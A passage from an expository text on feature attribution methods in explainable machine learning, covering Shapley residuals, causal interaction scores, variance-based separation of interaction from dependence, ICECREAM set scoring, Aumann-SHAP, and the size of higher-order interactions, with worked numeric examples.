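The Shapley value is 1.5, as before, and the size of the residual is √(4 × 0.75²) = 1.5. With two features, each feature's residual is always half the size of the dividend, so it is 0.5 in Model A (f = 2·x2). A residual is zero exactly when the feature adds the same amount to every coalition.

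A residual can show that a feature matters even when its Shapley value is 0. Kumar and colleagues describe an admissions model f = g + d − 2·g·d, where gender g and department d are each 1 or −1 and average 0. The college admits an applicant only if f is positive, which happens only when g and d differ. An applicant with g = d = 1 has an output of 0 and is rejected, but an applicant of the other gender would have been admitted. Each feature adds 1 if it comes first and −1 if it comes second, so both Shapley values are 0, while the residuals are 1.

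The same thing happened in their main experiment, which used sensor data to predict whether an office was occupied. They trained a small decision tree on the light level and the hour, then explained its predictions for 1,000 test cases. In one case, where the light level was 320 and the hour was 10, knowing the light level alone raised the estimated probability of occupancy from 0.24 to 0.40. But if the hour was already known, learning the light level lowered the probability from 0.25 to 0.01. The Shapley value for light averages these two changes, so it is only (0.16 − 0.24)/2 = −0.04, while its residual is 0.2.

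A large residual is a reason to distrust a feature's share, but it doesn't show which other features are involved. Residuals for groups help identify them. For f = x1 + 2·x2·x3 with independent features, x2 and x3 each have a nonzero residual but the group {x2, x3} has none, so these two interact only with each other. The exact calculation needs the value of every coalition, which limits it to about 20 to 30 features. Kumar and colleagues also leave open whether residuals help people make better decisions.

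### Interactions that the graph creates

All the methods so far take the value function v as given, so they also work with a causal one. Witter and colleagues show how to calculate the Shapley interaction index and n-Shapley values for do-interventions on a real outcome. Their method uses the same irreducible sets as their algorithm for do-Shapley values.

However, the scores don't separate an interaction in the equations from one that the graph creates. Take the earlier chain in which education affects income, income affects debts and debts affect repayment, now with linear equations. Setting education to the applicant's value raises the expected repayment by 2, setting income raises it by 5, and setting debts raises it by 9. The dividends are:

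| Coalition | Dividend |
|---|---|
| Education | 2 |
| Income | 5 |
| Debts | 9 |
| Education and income | −2 |
| Education and debts | −2 |
| Income and debts | −5 |
| All three | 2 |

There are three pairwise interactions and a three-way one, even though no equation contains a product. As in Model A, they arise because setting a later variable removes the effect of an earlier one. In a chain of any length, the dividend of a coalition is plus or minus the total effect of its earliest member, so a long chain of linear equations has interactions of every order. If we allow scores only up to pairs, n-Shapley and Faith-Shap both give education 1.67 instead of 2, because part of the three-way term goes into education's score.

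These interactions help someone choose what to change, since they show that intervening on both education and income would be redundant. But it would be a mistake to conclude that income strengthens or weakens the effect of education.

When we explain a model, we can detect this by also calculating the pair's score under marginal averaging. Kumar and colleagues prove that if a model is the sum of separate functions of two groups of features, the groups don't interact in the marginal value function, however strongly the features depend on each other. The pair in Model A scores 0 under marginal averaging and −1 under the causal value function, so the graph alone creates the −1. In Model B the scores are 3.5 and 3, so the product in f creates the interaction and the arrow X1 → X2 slightly reduces it. Because this check uses marginal averaging, it has the same problem with impossible inputs.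 When we explain a real outcome instead, we have no model to run, so we would first have to estimate how the outcome depends on its direct causes.

### Separating interaction from dependence

König and colleagues separate the two sources in a different setting, where v is the share of an outcome's variance that the features predict. As described earlier, they find the best additive approximation g₁(X1) + g₂(X2) to the best predictor and call the remainder h the pure interaction. They prove that

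v(12) − v(1) − v(2) = Var(h) − D,

where D = Var(E[g₁ | X2]) + Var(E[g₂ | X1]) + 2·Cov(g₁, g₂).

Var(h) is the part of the joint predictive power that requires an interaction. D depends only on the additive part and is zero if the features are independent. Its two variance terms measure how well each feature can substitute for the other, and the covariance shows whether their effects tend to reinforce or offset each other.

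In Model A, x1 alone explains 1 unit of variance, x2 alone explains 4, and the two together explain 4, so the left-hand side is −1. Since f is additive, Var(h) = 0 and D = 1, and the formula correctly attributes the whole −1 to dependence.

A positive left-hand side doesn't prove that features interact in f either. In one of König and colleagues' examples, homework adds four points to a student's exam result and a review session adds two. Half the students do each, but those who do their homework tend to skip the session. Attendance alone doesn't help predict the result, because the benefit of the session exactly offsets the missing homework. Homework alone explains a variance of 2.25 and attendance alone explains 0, but the two together explain 3, with the extra 0.75 coming entirely from the dependence between them.

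The method was also applied to data on about 6,500 wines. Removing residual sugar reduced predictive power more than removing almost any other feature, but sugar alone predicted quality poorly. Sugar makes wine denser, and sugar and density have opposite effects on quality, so each is informative mainly when the other is known. Citric acidity was among the best single predictors, but removing it from the full model made almost no difference because volatile acidity supplied most of the same information.

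The method has two limits here. It uses no causal graph, so it would give the same result for Model A whether X1 caused X2, X2 caused X1 or a hidden variable caused both. The pure interaction also depends on the joint distribution of the features as well as on f. In Model B, f is just the product of the features, but only 0.45 of the output's variance of 1.25 counts as pure interaction. When the features are correlated, their squares partly predict the product, and the additive approximation includes that part. If the features were independent, all of the variance would be pure interaction.

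### Scoring whole sets

Oesterle, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Single-Feature Importance with ICECREAM*, don't require the scores to add up at all. They ask how far setting a whole group of variables C makes the observed outcome y predictable. When C fixes the outcome completely, its score is 1. The general formula is

score(C) = 1 − log P(Y = y | do(C)) / log P(Y = y).

Their example is a cloud service that fails only if both of its components fail. Component 1 fails 10% of the time and component 2 fails 80% of the time, independently. In the table, 1 means failure.

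| Component 1 | Component 2 | Service | Score of 1 alone | Score of 2 alone | Score of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | −0.3 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −18.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

When both components work, either one is enough to keep the service running, so each gets a full score of 1. When both fail, only the pair fully explains the failure. The rarer failure still gets the higher individual score, and the two individual scores in this row add up to 1 because the logarithm turns a product of probabilities into a sum.

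To explain an outcome, the method tries groups of features from smallest to largest and returns the smallest ones that reach a chosen score. For the product of three binary features, the only complete explanation is the group of all three, so no credit moves to pairs or has to be divided. Oesterle and colleagues report that their method outperformed existing ones on synthetic and real data, both at explaining models and at finding the root causes of failures.

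The method returns a set of features, which suits an engineer who has to decide what to repair but is less useful to someone who wants to know how much each feature contributed. In Model A, the smallest complete explanation is x2 alone, so the method leaves out the part of x2 that came from x1. The search can also be slow. If the smallest complete explanation among 20 features contains ten of them, it has to check more than 430,000 smaller sets first.

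### Following a path

Aumann-SHAP, the path-based method of Belahcen and Mussard described earlier, still divides every interaction among its features, so it doesn't avoid the problem either.

Their experiments suggest that the path usually makes little difference. The few ranking changes in the credit data mostly occurred where interactions were large. In the heart disease case, cholesterol's contribution changed sign, but only from 0.0034 to −0.0044.

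They also tested the method on images of handwritten digits. Starting from a 1, they replaced pixels with those of a 7 in order of importance and counted how many it took for a neural network to give the 7 a probability of at least 50%. Aumann-SHAP needed four pixels, equal division needed five, and ranking the pixels by how much their brightness changed needed 14. To reach 90%, Aumann-SHAP and equal division both needed six. So nearly all of the improvement over the brightness ranking came from using Shapley values rather than from dividing interactions along a path.

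Aumann-SHAP moves the inputs independently, without using a causal graph, so it describes how the program responds to edited inputs. Belahcen and Mussard leave causal constraints to future work.

### How large are higher-order interactions?

Scoring only pairs would do little harm if interactions among three or more features were negligible. Bordt and von Luxburg extend their result about additive models to show that, under marginal averaging, n-Shapley, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap scores recover a model's terms exactly if no term involves more than n features. But with a causal value function, even the linear chain from education to repayment has a three-way term.

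Common models can rely on interactions among many more than two features. Bordt and von Luxburg found this in a random forest that predicts income from census data. The scores kept changing as they raised the number of features a single score could cover from one to two, then to four, and finally to all of them.

There is also evidence of interactions in neural networks, though mainly for pairs. Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, measured them in the language models GPT-2 and BERT by comparing the output for a full text with the outputs after removing either of two words, or both. In both models, interactions weakened steadily as the two words got further apart. They were often stronger between words of the same idiom. In a speech model, neighbouring sounds interacted more at a boundary between a consonant and a vowel than between two consonants.

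These patterns make sense, but pairwise scores can't show how much of the model's output depends on three or more words together. Singhvi and colleagues give "break a leg" as an example of an idiom, and its meaning requires all three words. As with a product of three features, pairs of these words may get high scores even though they have no special meaning by themselves.

An analyst who can choose the model can instead use an additive one with only a few interactions. Bordt and von Luxburg note that on tabular data, such models are often about as accurate as more complex ones. Their interaction terms are part of the formula, so the analyst can plot them directly instead of estimating them afterwards. This makes f easier to understand, but a causal explanation would still have to account for the interactions that the graph creates.
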